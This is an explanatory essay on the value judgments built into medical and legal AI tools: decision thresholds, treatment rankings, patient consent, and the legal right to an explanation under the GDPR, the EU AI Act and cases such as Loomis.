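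$$t = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

Only the ratio of *B* to *H* matters, so nobody has to measure either of them separately.

Suppose the clinic has set its threshold at 10%, which makes sense only if *B* is nine times *H*. The patient may disagree. Say he is 84, takes blood thinners and spent months recovering from an infected wound after his last minor operation. If he waits, the doctor will photograph the mole again in three months, so for him *B* is only the benefit of catching a cancer three months sooner. He thinks this matters four times as much as avoiding an unneeded biopsy, which gives him a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. His risk of 15.5% is above the clinic's threshold, so the software recommends a biopsy, but it is below his own threshold, so by his own values he should wait.

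He and the clinic could agree on every fact about the tool and still disagree about the biopsy. A more accurate tool might end the disagreement by putting his risk above 20% or below 10%, but it could not show which threshold was right.

Few patients think in ratios, so the doctor could ask the patient how many harmless moles he would have removed to catch one cancer three months sooner. An answer of nine corresponds to a threshold of 10%, and four to 20%. At this patient's level of risk, the true figure is between five and six. His answer will be rough. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe several formal ways of measuring how people value health outcomes, and warn that the answers can depend on how someone frames the question. If the patient might as easily have said six as four, the doctor should talk it over with him before relying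 on his answer.

*B* also depends on facts. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites a trial in which doctors started chemotherapy earlier because of a rise in CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, but the patients did not live longer. If early treatment achieves nothing, *B* is small no matter how much a patient wants to catch the disease early.

A clinic can also check whether a tool is useful to people with different values. Yu and colleagues mention decision curve analysis, which calculates a tool's net benefit at a range of thresholds. For *n* patients,

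$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{n} - \frac{\text{wrong flags}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

Among 1,000 patients, the mole tool flags 18 moles correctly and 98 wrongly. At a threshold of 10%, removing every flagged mole does as much good as catching about seven cancers with no unneeded biopsies. At 20%, removing them all does more harm than good, so if all the patients shared the old man's values, the clinic would do better to remove none of the flagged moles.

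### Choices that shape the estimate

The threshold is easy to find because it is a single number. Developers make other value judgments earlier, such as what the tool should predict. They could train the mole tool to detect every melanoma, or only those likely to spread. Some melanomas grow too slowly to harm elderly patients, so a tool that detects every melanoma could do well in a validation study and still lead to operations that don't help them.

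Developers also decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error, and training then adjusts the tool to minimise the total penalty. Suppose a cautious version of the mole tool misses 2 of the 20 cancers among 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 98 harmless moles, while a stricter version misses 6 cancers and wrongly flags 29. If every error counts the same, the stricter version is better, with 35 errors to the cautious version's 100. But if missing a cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms, the cautious version is better, with a penalty of 138 against 149.

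Models that people can read also contain value judgments. Yu and colleagues discuss the standard equation for estimating kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, because this brought the estimate closer to a direct measurement, which takes more work. Major hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force later recommended an equation without race. No one could tell from reading the old equation whether accuracy should matter more than fair access to transplants.

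Sometimes nobody has weighed the errors. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* notes that guidelines often use round numbers because they are easy to remember, even when a different threshold would put patients at less risk. The skin clinic may have chosen 10% for the same reason. The threshold still implies that catching a cancer matters nine times as much as avoiding an unneeded biopsy, even if no one at the clinic believes that.

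### Ranking treatments by survival

A system that recommends treatments has to compare different kinds of outcome, such as a longer life and less pain. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) examined IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. Watson ranked them by disease-free survival, meaning how long patients live without the cancer returning. Doctors could look up the side effects of each treatment separately.

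McDougall objects that this applies one goal to everybody, although some people with a terminal illness want more treatment and others want comfort. The ranking also looks like a discovery about which treatment is best, so the doctor and patient may not notice that it depends on a goal. She fears a return to "doctor knows best", with a computer in the doctor's place. She expects the reply that patients can consider the list in light of their own values, and answers that those values should determine the ranking rather than be applied afterwards.

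Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that McDougall confuses advice based on evidence with the decision itself. A patient who prefers comfort can refuse the top-ranked treatment. But a doctor with ten minutes may discuss only the treatments the system recommends, and the patient can't choose a treatment he hasn't heard of.

McDougall wants "value-flexible" systems that rank treatments by each patient's goals. *Data over dialogue* (2025) notes that medical AI systems do not currently use patients' values as inputs, and warns that using them could make communication between doctors and patients worse. A doctor who already has a patient's answers on a form may be less likely to ask what the patient wants.

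### Leaving the threshold to the patient

In 2022, the philosopher Jonathan Birch and three colleagues made a similar argument about diagnosis. Many systems that read medical images produce a probability of cancer, which the software can then convert into a recommendation, such as advising further tests above 70%. Birch and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every patient, because people differ in how much they fear missed cancers and false alarms. They want the software either to show the probability, so that the doctor and patient can choose a threshold together, or to combine it with the patient's attitude to risk. They suggest measuring that attitude with a questionnaire like the ones financial advisers give to investors.

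They accept that the wording of the questions could influence the answers, and that patients without clear preferences would still need a default threshold. The clinic cannot avoid making a value judgment when it chooses that default. The doctor can tell patients what it is and change it for those who object, but she can't always do this freely because clinics have limited staff. Breast-screening staff quoted in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* worried that a threshold set too low would cause unnecessary follow-up procedures and disrupt their work. A patient who wants a biopsy at a 1% risk may take an appointment from someone who needs it more.

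This argument comes from an older one about science in general. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgments because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

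Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do, much as Birch and colleagues want software to show patients a probability. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. The skin clinic's 15.5% depends on which moles pathologists judged cancerous in the validation study. Pathologists sometimes disagree about borderline moles, and one who is especially afraid of missing a melanoma may call more of them cancer. Showing the patient the probability gives him control over the biggest value judgment, because he can reject the clinic's 10% threshold, but the pathologists' thresholds also involve value judgments, and he cannot adjust those.

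### Recommendations that a patient can assess

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a medical decision must fit the patient's values, and that the patient must be able to see why it does. In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, but she wants to be there for her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor, Bob, would choose chemotherapy. An opaque algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. Its developers trained it to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Bob can't explain the recommendation, but he passes it on to Alice because the algorithm's recommendations produce better results on average than doctors' judgment.

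Bob knows what the algorithm maximises, and that Alice wants something slightly different. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that he still can't tell whether to follow its recommendation. Perhaps chemotherapy would not keep Alice alive for six months anyway, or would make her so ill that she would rather not have it, or the recommendation depends on a trade-off between time and comfort that she would reject. If Bob automatically follows or ignores the algorithm, he may be making her choice for her.

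They don't think trust can solve this. Suppose Bob told Alice that he had known her for 30 years and that palliative care was best for her. He might be right, and she might have good reason to believe him, but he would still be making a decision that belongs to her. This supports a version of the understanding view. Alice has to understand how the treatment serves her goals, but she can do that without knowing how the algorithm works.

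An accurate account of the algorithm might even mislead a patient. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine that it recommends palliative care for a man called Hal partly because he plays badminton. If Hal learns this, he may reject the advice as absurd. But he loves food and would hate to spend his last months with the nausea and mouth sores that chemotherapy would cause, so he has a good reason to choose palliative care whatever the algorithm relied on. Muralidharan and colleagues are right about Hal, but his doctor should still want to know about the badminton, because it is a reason to trust the algorithm less with the next patient.

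They propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI. One part recommends a treatment. Another, probably a language model, writes one or more arguments for the recommendation, making clear what the patient would have to care about for it to be right. These arguments need not describe how the system reached its recommendation. For Alice, the language model might write that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and make her moderately unwell. Bob would check this against medical knowledge. If Alice answered that six months is exactly what she wants, they would choose chemotherapy.

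If Bob and Alice base their decision on an argument they have checked, they can honestly give it as their reason, even though a machine wrote it. But the proposal helps only when Bob can check the argument. If published studies show that chemotherapy would add six months, he could have told Alice so himself. If the algorithm has detected something about her that no study covers, the language model may lack that information and give an irrelevant argument for a good recommendation. A language model can also make a bad recommendation sound convincing, so Bob should ask it for the best argument for chemotherapy too.

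### Disclosing values without opening the model

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, thinks a system's built-in values do little harm if the doctor knows what they are and discusses the options properly with the patient. One of his examples is DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses to control blood sugar. This can increase the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which a patient who lives alone might care more about avoiding. A doctor who knows the system's aim can discuss a less strict target with him, even if she can't follow how the system calculated the dose.

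This reply works well for the mole tool, because the doctor needs only the patient's risk and the clinic's threshold. It fails for Alice, because the algorithm has combined several predictions into one recommendation and Bob cannot separate them. The developer could fix this without anyone examining the algorithm's inner workings, by making it predict, for each treatment, the chance that Alice will live six months and the chance that she will be severely ill. Researchers could validate each prediction, and Alice could weigh them herself.

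Muralidharan and colleagues consider limiting AI to medical facts in this way. They answer that systems such as Watson already make recommendations that depend on values, and will probably continue to. That may be true, but it gives a hospital no reason to buy such a system. They add that people may want a justification for factual claims too, which a good validation study can partly provide. More seriously, developers have to guess which outcomes patients will care about. A violinist might worry less about nausea than about numb fingers, which some chemotherapy drugs can cause.

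Chatbots are harder to adjust because their values are not stored as a threshold that someone can look up. Researchers can still infer those values from the chatbots' choices. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models and 25 US-based doctors 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one case, the choice was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will or let him leave. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. The models answered each case ten times, and most models gave the same answer nearly every time in more than four-fifths of the cases.

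From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's good, avoiding harm and justice. Eight models fell within the range of the individual doctors. The other four gave the patient's wishes only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. These figures are uncertain because, when other doctors reassessed which values each option served, the most important value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, although the models least like the doctors mostly stayed the same. The results may not apply to newer versions of the models.

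The models' answers usually gave considerations on both sides before the choice. A patient who read such an answer could easily think the choice had been close, even though the model would have made the same choice nearly every time.

*Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a proposal to test clinical tools on cases like these and publish the results on a label. A label could show Bob that a chatbot tends to give little weight to patients' wishes, but not whether this affected its advice about Alice. He could test this by changing her wishes in his question and seeing whether the recommendation changed. Chandak and colleagues tried something similar with three models. Rewording the cases changed fewer than 9% of the answers, while reversing the values at stake changed 23%.

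### Doctors and guidelines have hidden values too

Hatherley also argues that value judgments are not unique to AI. A textbook that puts control of blood sugar first contains the same value judgment as DreaMed Advisor Pro, and doctors diagnose illnesses at thresholds that vary from one doctor to another. Guidelines contain thresholds too. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), recommendations on bowel cancer screening imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for people aged 50 to 75. An unusually fit 78-year-old might reasonably object to being held to the higher threshold.

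Hatherley is right that it would be inconsistent to condemn hidden values only in software, which is also a reason for doctors and guideline panels to be more open about theirs. But a patient can ask a doctor why she wants to operate at a risk of 15.5%, and she may change her mind as they talk. If she doesn't, he can see another doctor with a different threshold. If every clinic in the region uses the same software, a second opinion may depend on the same threshold as the first. Chandak and colleagues have a similar worry about a single model advising large numbers of patients.

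A clinic can look up the threshold its software uses, while a doctor may not know her own. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes AI as an opportunity to make professionals' unspoken values explicit. The skin clinic could do this by printing its threshold beside each recommendation, with a note that 10% means accepting nine unneeded biopsies to catch one cancer.

### When other people bear the cost

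Judges face the same problem when they use a risk score to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* quotes a criticism, made about bail, that machine-learning researchers usually study how to get from data to a prediction and neglect how to get from the prediction to a decision. Suppose a tool labels a defendant "high risk" because police rearrest 25% of people with his score before trial. If the judge detains everyone with that score, she will jail three people who would not have been rearrested for each one who would. By the formula, she is treating the benefit of preventing one rearrest as at least three times the harm of needlessly detaining one person.

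Many people would reject that ratio. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A judge who gave needless detention ten times the weight of a missed rearrest would set the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%. Blackstone was writing about punishment, and a lower threshold may be defensible for a short detention before trial. But the label "high risk" doesn't show that someone chose a threshold, or what the tool predicts. A score that counts any rearrest treats assault and shoplifting alike, though preventing an assault matters far more.

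Unlike the doctor, the judge cannot settle the threshold by asking the person affected. The defendant would suffer from being detained needlessly, while other people would benefit if detention prevented a crime, so he has reason to choose a threshold close to 100%. Possible victims have reason to choose a much lower one. Lawmakers or the courts therefore have to set the threshold openly, and the judge has to be able to defend it to a defendant who would have chosen a different one.

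## Explaining the decision to the person affected

What a professional should tell the person affected by her decision depends partly on what that person can do next. If an AI tool flags a patient's mole, he has to decide whether to have it removed, so he needs to know his risk and his alternatives. A claimant whose benefit has stopped can appeal, but she can't argue her case well unless she knows what the office thinks she did. Someone refused a loan may accept the decision and want to know how to qualify next year. The tool's error rates would help the patient decide, but they wouldn't help the loan applicant work out how to qualify.

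An American who discussed automated decisions for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show people that they have no reason to appeal, which would save them and the office a lot of trouble. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) adds that giving reasons can improve the decision itself. A doctor who has to tell a patient why she wants to operate may notice that she has no good reason, even if the patient would never have challenged her.

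### Standing up for one's own interests

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her interests to decision-makers, hold them to account for mistakes and adapt her conduct to their rules. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, lacks this ability. Police arrest him without telling him the charge, he never learns the rules of the court, and a year later two men execute him. He could neither have avoided punishment by behaving differently nor shown that the court had made a mistake.

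Vredenburgh thinks opaque algorithms put people in a similar position. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model of teachers' performance to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its developer kept the details secret, so teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. She limits the right to an explanation to cases where an institution holds power over people who can't realistically avoid it, and this certainly covers a benefits office.

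She thinks people are owed the general rules, the main reasons for them and, so that they can plan, information about what tends to satisfy them. She does not think people are usually owed an account of how a system processed their own case. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half, when she earned nothing. The system would assume that she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when she was claiming benefits. Once people knew the method, they could show that their debts were wrong.

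Knowing the general rule was enough here because the mistake was in the rule, which anyone could understand. If the office had instead recorded the woman's wages incorrectly, she would have needed to know which figure it had used. Nobody can state a neural network's rule so briefly. Vredenburgh suggests describing such a system with a simpler model, and accepts that the description will sometimes be inaccurate. When the stakes are high and an institution is harming people or withholding something they are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that prevent them from learning how to comply.

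She also wants institutions to provide free experts. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. Kyle Behm, a job applicant, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Most applicants would not have known what to do with that result, but Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint.

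Advice meant to help people plan can also cause problems. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have qualified with another $300 a month. She could earn it by working at night, but she might then have to pay for childcare or give up a course that would have led to a better job. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) criticises explanations of this kind for ignoring how a change would affect the rest of a person's life. At a minimum, it calls for decision-makers to disclose how they generate these explanations, since they have a lot of power in choosing which changes to mention.

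### Doubts about the right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right, because an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what they need. They accept that some unjustified decisions would be caught only through an explanation, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to know how rare such cases are, because people who get no explanation may never discover that a decision was wrong. Rights can also be worth having for rare cases. For example, all defendants are entitled to hear the charge, even though most may be guilty.

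Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people's reasons for wanting explanations require something automated systems can hardly provide, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead. But a claimant whose benefits have been stopped wants to know whether the office was right to stop them, and outcomes can't show that, even if they can show that the system stops too many people's payments.

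Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, argue that individual rights in privacy law have burdened people unreasonably, and worry that information about an algorithm may give people only "an illusion of remedy". They want more attention to other measures, such as impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act for users. These measures fit well with Vredenburgh's free experts. She also says that an explanation of why an office refused a benefit can't overturn the refusal without an appeals process. A benefits office should therefore provide the explanation, someone to help the claimant use it and someone with the power to change the decision.

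These doubts mostly concern decisions that institutions impose on people. They are much weaker when a patient has to consent, because no auditor or agency can decide for him whether he wants surgery.

### What a patient needs to know before consenting

The leading British case on consent concerns Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Women with diabetes have a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her this, because serious harm to the baby was unlikely and the obstetrician thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

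In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Narrow exceptions apply, such as in emergencies. In 2023 the court added that doctors can use their professional judgment to decide which alternatives are reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment.

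In the skin clinic, this test clearly covers the risks of surgery and the option of photographing the mole again in three months. To compare them, the patient needs to know that his chance of cancer is 15.5%, and whether that figure holds for people with his skin type. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* suggests giving people the performance figures for their own group and letting them choose whether to use the AI.

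The doctor's duty to mention the AI at all is less clear. Glenn Cohen argued in 2020 that American law on informed consent generally does not require it, though he allowed exceptions, such as when a patient asks. Hatherley argued in 2024 that doctors have no ethical duty to disclose it either, and worried that compulsory disclosure could help hospitals and developers avoid accountability, since they could say the patient knew. Doctors don't usually list the textbooks and colleagues they consulted, so this position is reasonable when the AI only prompted a doctor to look at something she then confirmed herself.

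But if the flag is her main reason for advising surgery, she can't honestly explain her advice without mentioning it. Hatherley's worry is a good reason to make clear that consenting does not transfer responsibility to the patient, but it doesn't justify leaving the AI out of the explanation.

### Consent for governance

The World Medical Association says doctors should tell patients about AI's role in their care "where possible". It recognises that patients often can't fully understand the technology, and says informed consent may then extend to "consent for governance". Under this model, patients place justified trust in doctors, hospitals and regulators to protect them.

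Patients already place a similar trust in others when they have an anaesthetic, and few would want an explanation of neural networks before a mole check. But that trust isn't justified if nobody has tested the tool properly, because the checks the patient is relying on don't exist. Consent for governance also can't replace consent to the operation. The patient can let regulators decide whether the software is safe to sell, but they don't know that he takes blood thinners or how much he would mind a scar.

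The association would also let patients refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment where feasible. If AI is too deeply built into the system for that, the association asks hospitals to keep the patient's data anonymous and untraceable. This protects privacy, but it doesn't help a patient who refused AI because he wanted a person to judge his mole. A clinic could help him more by having a doctor examine the mole before seeing the tool's result.

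### When a score counts as the decision

The European Union gives people stronger legal rights to explanations than most places do. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. She also has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

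The word "solely" seemed to let organisations avoid the rule by having a human approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method only in outline, claiming trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

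In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, the lender could have said it didn't know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA could have said it hadn't decided anything.

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out a similar paradox in medicine. Because a clinician usually makes the formal decision, the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation. After SCHUFA, a patient whose clinic removes every mole the AI flags without further thought could argue that the flag was the real decision. But he might not win, because that case concerned a refused loan, not an operation that a patient could decline.

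In a second case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't readily understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

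A company using an opaque system could sometimes meet this standard, because companies can give counterfactual explanations even when they can't follow how a system works. But a plausible explanation that nobody has checked against the system's behaviour would not meet it, since the court asked for the principles "actually applied".

### The new right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*) creates a separate right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

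The required explanation does not have to say why the AI produced its output. A benefits office could probably comply by telling a claimant that a system reported undeclared income, that an official compared the report with her payslips, and that the office stopped her payments because her March wages exceeded the limit, all of which she could check.

The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement, but not critical infrastructure. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *High-risk AI systems* that medical devices come under Annex I instead. Article 86 therefore does not cover most medical AI, although Ankolekar describes the Act as giving patients a legal basis for demanding transparency about AI that influences their care. The tool's status as a high-risk medical device does not by itself give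 the skin clinic's patient a right under Article 86.

Annex III includes a few uses in health, such as emergency triage and pricing health insurance. The European Commission gives another example of a covered use, a system that evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not covered, as long as its results don't affect who gets access.

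Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc takes this to mean that a person who can get one under the GDPR has to use the GDPR.

It is unclear whether the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act has taken effect. Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 then postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027. But the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. An organisation could reply that the postponed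 parts include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so no system in Annex III officially counts as high-risk yet.

The postponed parts also include Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III helps make a decision about them. Until December 2027, a claimant may therefore have a right to an explanation of the AI's role even though the AI Act doesn't require anyone to tell her that AI was used.

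### How much people care about explanations

In a 2021 study, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues asked two citizens' juries in the UK to weigh accuracy against explanation in AI decisions. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. They compared three imaginary AI systems, which ranged from a less accurate one that explained its decisions to a more accurate one that did not. In the two health scenarios, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, jurors favoured accuracy. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy.

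The jurors who favoured accuracy considered efficiency and the effects of a wrong decision. Those who favoured explanation thought it would help people improve their prospects and help humans find bias. This difference makes sense because a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly, while a rejected job applicant has time to use an explanation and may suspect unfairness.

Danish evidence from the same year is less favourable to opaque medical tools. Thomas Ploug and colleagues asked 1,027 adults to choose between hypothetical AI systems for hospitals, and calculated how much each feature influenced their choices. A doctor's final responsibility for the decision accounted for 47% of the total weight, explainability for 27% and testing for discrimination for 15%. Accuracy, the severity of the disease and the type of decision shared the remaining 11%. But these weights depend on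 the options the researchers offered, and accuracy would probably have mattered more if the systems had differed more in accuracy. The British jurors also had days to discuss what an inaccurate system could do to a patient.

Both studies are five years old, from before chatbots that give fluent explanations for their answers became common. Both also asked about imaginary systems, and neither can settle what a particular patient should be told. If most people prefer the more accurate tool, a hospital has a good reason to buy it, but a patient who wants to know why he needs surgery is still entitled to an answer.

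### A bad answer and a good one

Suppose the doctor in the skin clinic looks at a mole and can't tell whether it is suspicious. The tool then flags it. She looks again, notices a slightly uneven border and advises surgery. The patient asks why, and she says:

"The border's a bit uneven, so I'd like to take it off. The computer agrees with me, and it's 90% accurate. It's a very minor procedure. Can you sign here?"

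This answer is short, confident and easy to understand, and many patients would be happy with it. The border is uneven, and the accuracy figure is correct. But the border was not why she advised surgery. "Agrees with me" suggests that she and the tool reached the same conclusion independently, when she was undecided until she saw its flag. The patient may also take "90% accurate" to mean that he has a 90% chance of cancer, which is nearly six times the real figure. He also doesn't learn that he could wait.

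She could have said:

"I'd like to cut this mole out and send it to the laboratory, mainly because a computer program flagged your photograph. I looked at the mole before I saw the result, and I couldn't tell whether it was cancer. Out of every 100 people here with a flagged mole, about 15 have cancer and 85 don't, so yours is probably harmless. Nobody can tell you what the program picked up, but researchers have checked its results against laboratory tests, including for plenty of people with skin like yours. The operation would leave a scar, and there's a small risk of infection. Or we could take another photograph in three months. That might save you an operation, but if it's a melanoma, it could grow in that time. I think that risk is worse than a scar, so I'd have it out now. You might see it differently. Is there anything about the operation that worries you?"

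She knows no more about why the tool flagged the mole than she did in the bad answer, but this time she gives the reason she acted on, tells him what the flag means for someone like him, and shows him which parts of the decision rest on her own values. He can now tell her that his last wound took months to heal, or ask a dermatologist for a second opinion.

The good answer takes little more than a minute to say, but the patient may not understand all of it. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and suggests judging explanations by whether patients can answer questions about them afterwards. The doctor could ask him to say in his own words how likely he is to have cancer and what would happen if he waited. If he says the computer found cancer, she needs to explain again before he signs anything.

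She would also have to change the answer for a patient with very dark skin if the validation study had included almost nobody like him. She could say, "I don't know how reliable the program is for your skin, so I wouldn't base a decision on its result. I'd like a dermatologist to look at the mole first."

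## Writing reasons as a judge or official

Unlike the patient in the skin clinic, who can turn down surgery if the doctor's answer doesn't satisfy him, a defendant can't turn down a prison sentence and a claimant can't keep a benefit that an office has stopped. This is one reason the law often makes judges and officials put their reasons in writing. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an official who stops someone's welfare payments must state the reasons and indicate the evidence, but need not write a full legal opinion.

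### What written reasons do

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. An official who stops a woman's benefit because her March wages exceeded the limit commits himself to doing the same to anyone else whose wages exceed it, unless he can point to a relevant difference, and later claimants can hold him to that commitment.

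An official whose only written reason is that the system flagged someone has committed himself to very little. He will presumably treat everyone the system flags the same way, but he can't say in advance who they will be, and a software update may change who gets flagged. If two people with the same wages and the same kind of household got different results, neither could tell whether the office had been inconsistent.

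Written reasons can also show that somebody considered the case. In Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies (1999), expert witnesses disagreed about structural problems in a flat, and the trial judge said little more than that he preferred the defendants' expert. The English Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the buyers could not tell why they had lost. It added that having to give reasons concentrates a judge's mind. A judge who wrote only that he preferred a computer's conclusion would also leave the losing side unable to tell why it had lost.

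Reasons also give a reviewer something to examine. Under SEC v. Chenery (1943), American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and its lawyers can't defend it later on new grounds. If an official relied on a score and gave no other ground, the court can assess only the score.

Schauer pointed out that many legal decisions come without reasons. Juries convict people without explaining why, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear most appeals in a single line. But jurors have heard the evidence in open court, where the defendant's lawyer could challenge it, and they usually have to agree on a verdict. An AI score has no comparable procedure behind it unless someone provides one.

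Danielle Citron, another legal scholar, described what can happen without such a procedure in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Due process is the American constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty, property or other protected interests. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits software, and one of these rules cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, against state law. The programmers had in effect changed the law without the authority to do so. Citron wanted the software to record the rules and facts behind each decision, and officials who hear appeals to explain in detail why they relied on the computer's findings.

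### Independent grounds for a sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The developer kept the formula secret and said he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

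In State v. Loomis (2016), the defendant argued that he could not challenge a risk score produced by a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence because the judge had explained that other, independent factors supported it. But the court limited how judges may use such scores. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, judges can't use a score to justify a longer or shorter sentence, though they can use it to help choose conditions of probation or decide whether someone qualifies for a programme outside prison. Reports that include a score must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates Black offenders as riskier than they are.

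Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The requirement of independent grounds does give defendants some protection. A judge can't lawfully send someone to prison with only a number as the written reason, and an appeal court can check whether the other grounds are true and would support the sentence. But it can't easily check whether they were the judge's actual reasons.

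The court relied partly on the sentencing judge's statement, at a hearing after the sentence, that he had used the scores to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. He may have been sincere, but he had already seen the scores, so he could not find out what he would have done without them. The radiologists who were shown wrong suggestions while grading mammograms would probably also have said that they had judged the images for themselves.

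The condition also makes the score's purpose unclear, because a judge whose other grounds are enough to settle the sentence doesn't need it. A defender of the ruling could answer that the score is still useful as corroboration, as a second witness is useful when the first was already convincing. But the defence can question a witness, whereas a secret score may only make the judge more confident, and Loomis had no way to show that this confidence was unwarranted.

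Courts could enforce the condition better if judges wrote down a provisional sentence and their reasons for it before opening the risk report, as the doctor in the skin clinic writes a line about the mole before seeing the tool's answer. A judge who then raised the sentence would have to explain why, and under the Loomis rules the score could not be the explanation.

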